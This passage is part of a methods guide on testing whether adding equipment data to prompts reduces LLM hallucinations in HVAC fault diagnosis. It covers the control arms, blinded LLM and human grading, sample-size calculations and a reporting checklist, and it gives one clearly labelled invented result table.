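The set should also cover several kinds of equipment, because a prompt could be as specialised as the fine-tuned model described in *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026). Fine-tuning raised that model's accuracy on air-handler faults from 29.5% to nearly 100%. The model handled new air-handler data well but needed separate training for chillers and other equipment.

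Next, the team prepares the added data. Whoever describes the parts should not know which fault each case contains, so that the descriptions cover a valve's function and normal readings without hinting at the diagnosis. Any extra sensor readings should be ones that a real building would have.

The team develops its prompt on one group of faults and settles the wording before testing it on the rest. Freeman and colleagues chose their data fields from about 20 candidates after informal trials. This is a reasonable way to develop a prompt, but the faults used in those trials shouldn't count in the final result. The team should also write down its definition of a hallucination and its main comparison in advance.

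The experiment then has three arms, or groups of answers written under different conditions. The baseline prompt supplies the raw data, and the test prompt supplies the enriched data. A length-matched control supplies the raw data but asks for about as many words as the test prompt produced during development. If the control's grades improve as much as the test prompt's, the extra equipment data probably isn't the cause.

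A judge from another model family reads one answer at a time, with no label showing its source. It also receives the known cause and the complete equipment record, which must be the same for all three arms. If the judge saw only the raw data, it might mark a true detail from the enriched record as unsupported. The judge records separately whether the answer contains a false statement, whether it gives the right cause, and whether the model abstained. The team can also grade clarity, but only as a separate score.

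Two checks would show whether the judge is reliable enough for this use. First, the team can run the baseline prompt twice and treat the second set of answers as if it came from a new prompt. The measured reduction should be zero, apart from chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a similar test with two samples from one model. Second, the team can plant known errors in some answers and count how many the judge finds.

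A judge can pass a test on identical answers by calling every pair a tie, so passing doesn't show that it can detect real differences. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) showed judges 102 pairs of identical answers, and two models never preferred either copy. But under strict instructions, one of the two picked the better of two different answers only 59% of the time.

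People then grade a random sample of answers from every arm, perhaps 100 per arm, without seeing the judge's verdicts or knowing which prompt produced which answer. They need to see the known cause as they grade, because experience with the equipment may not be enough. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of industrial maintenance knowledge, people who reported such experience answered only 43.8% of the air-handler questions and 41.7% of the chiller questions correctly. With human labels from every arm, the team can correct for differences in the judge's error rate between arms.

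Finally, the team reports abstentions and correct answers beside the errors. Here is an invented result:

| Outcome | Baseline | Length-matched control | Equipment data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right cause, no false statement | 45% | 46% | 58% |
| At least one false statement | 40% | 39% | 30% |
| Abstained | 15% | 15% | 12% |

In this case, neither length nor caution explains the 10-point fall in hallucinated answers, and the model also gave more correct diagnoses.

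### How many tasks the test needs

The number of tasks depends on the smallest improvement the team wants to be able to detect. Suppose it wants an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, at the usual 5% level, if the hallucination rate really falls from 40% to 30%. This chance is called the power of the test. With different tasks in each arm, the number needed per arm is

$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar h(1-\bar h)}+0.84\sqrt{h_B(1-h_B)+h_T(1-h_T)}\right)^2}{(h_B-h_T)^2},$$

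where $\bar h$ is the average of the two rates, here 35%. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The top of the fraction is about 3.56 and the bottom is 0.01, so the team needs about 356 tasks per arm, or 712 for the main comparison. The length-matched control adds another 356.

Smaller improvements take far more tasks to detect, about 2,300 per arm for a fall from 40% to 36%. Grader errors also raise the number. If the judge catches 90% of hallucinated answers and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones in both arms, a fall from 40% to 30% will appear as one from 39% to 30.5%, and detecting it will take about 490 tasks per arm.

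Testing both prompts on the same tasks reduces the number of tasks needed. If the model hallucinates only with the baseline prompt on 18% of tasks and only with the test prompt on another 8%, about 200 shared tasks are enough to detect the 10-point difference. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a general formula for such paired comparisons, and Chandrahas's evalci software can estimate the required number of tasks by simulation.

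Running the same tasks more times can't replace adding tasks. In one of Miller's examples, a 198-question test can reliably detect a difference of 13.2 points between two models if each answers every question once, and 7.5 points if each answers ten times. With only one question, the smallest detectable difference under the same formula is at least about 93 points, however many times the models answer it.

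The tasks also have to differ from one another. Nine sets of readings from the same stuck damper are more like one task than nine. If the tasks in each arm come in groups of nine and the correlation within a group is 0.1, the team needs 1.8 times as many tasks, or about 640 per arm. The public collections contain many readings but a limited number of fault types, so finding enough distinct faults may be the hardest part of the study.

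### A reporting checklist

A report on a test like this one should include:

- the full wording of both prompts, the model version and settings, and when the team fixed the test prompt
- how many prompts the team tried, including those that didn't help
- the number of distinct tasks, where they came from, and how many times the model answered each
- the definition of a hallucination, including how graders treated omissions, hedged claims and true details missing from the reference
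- what the judge saw, including any reference answer and any label identifying the prompt
- the hallucination rate under each prompt, what it is a share of, and an interval for the difference
- correct answers, abstentions and average answer length under each prompt
- the judge's detection and false-alarm rates for each prompt, and the number of human labels behind them
- the results of the length-matched control, the repeated baseline and the planted errors
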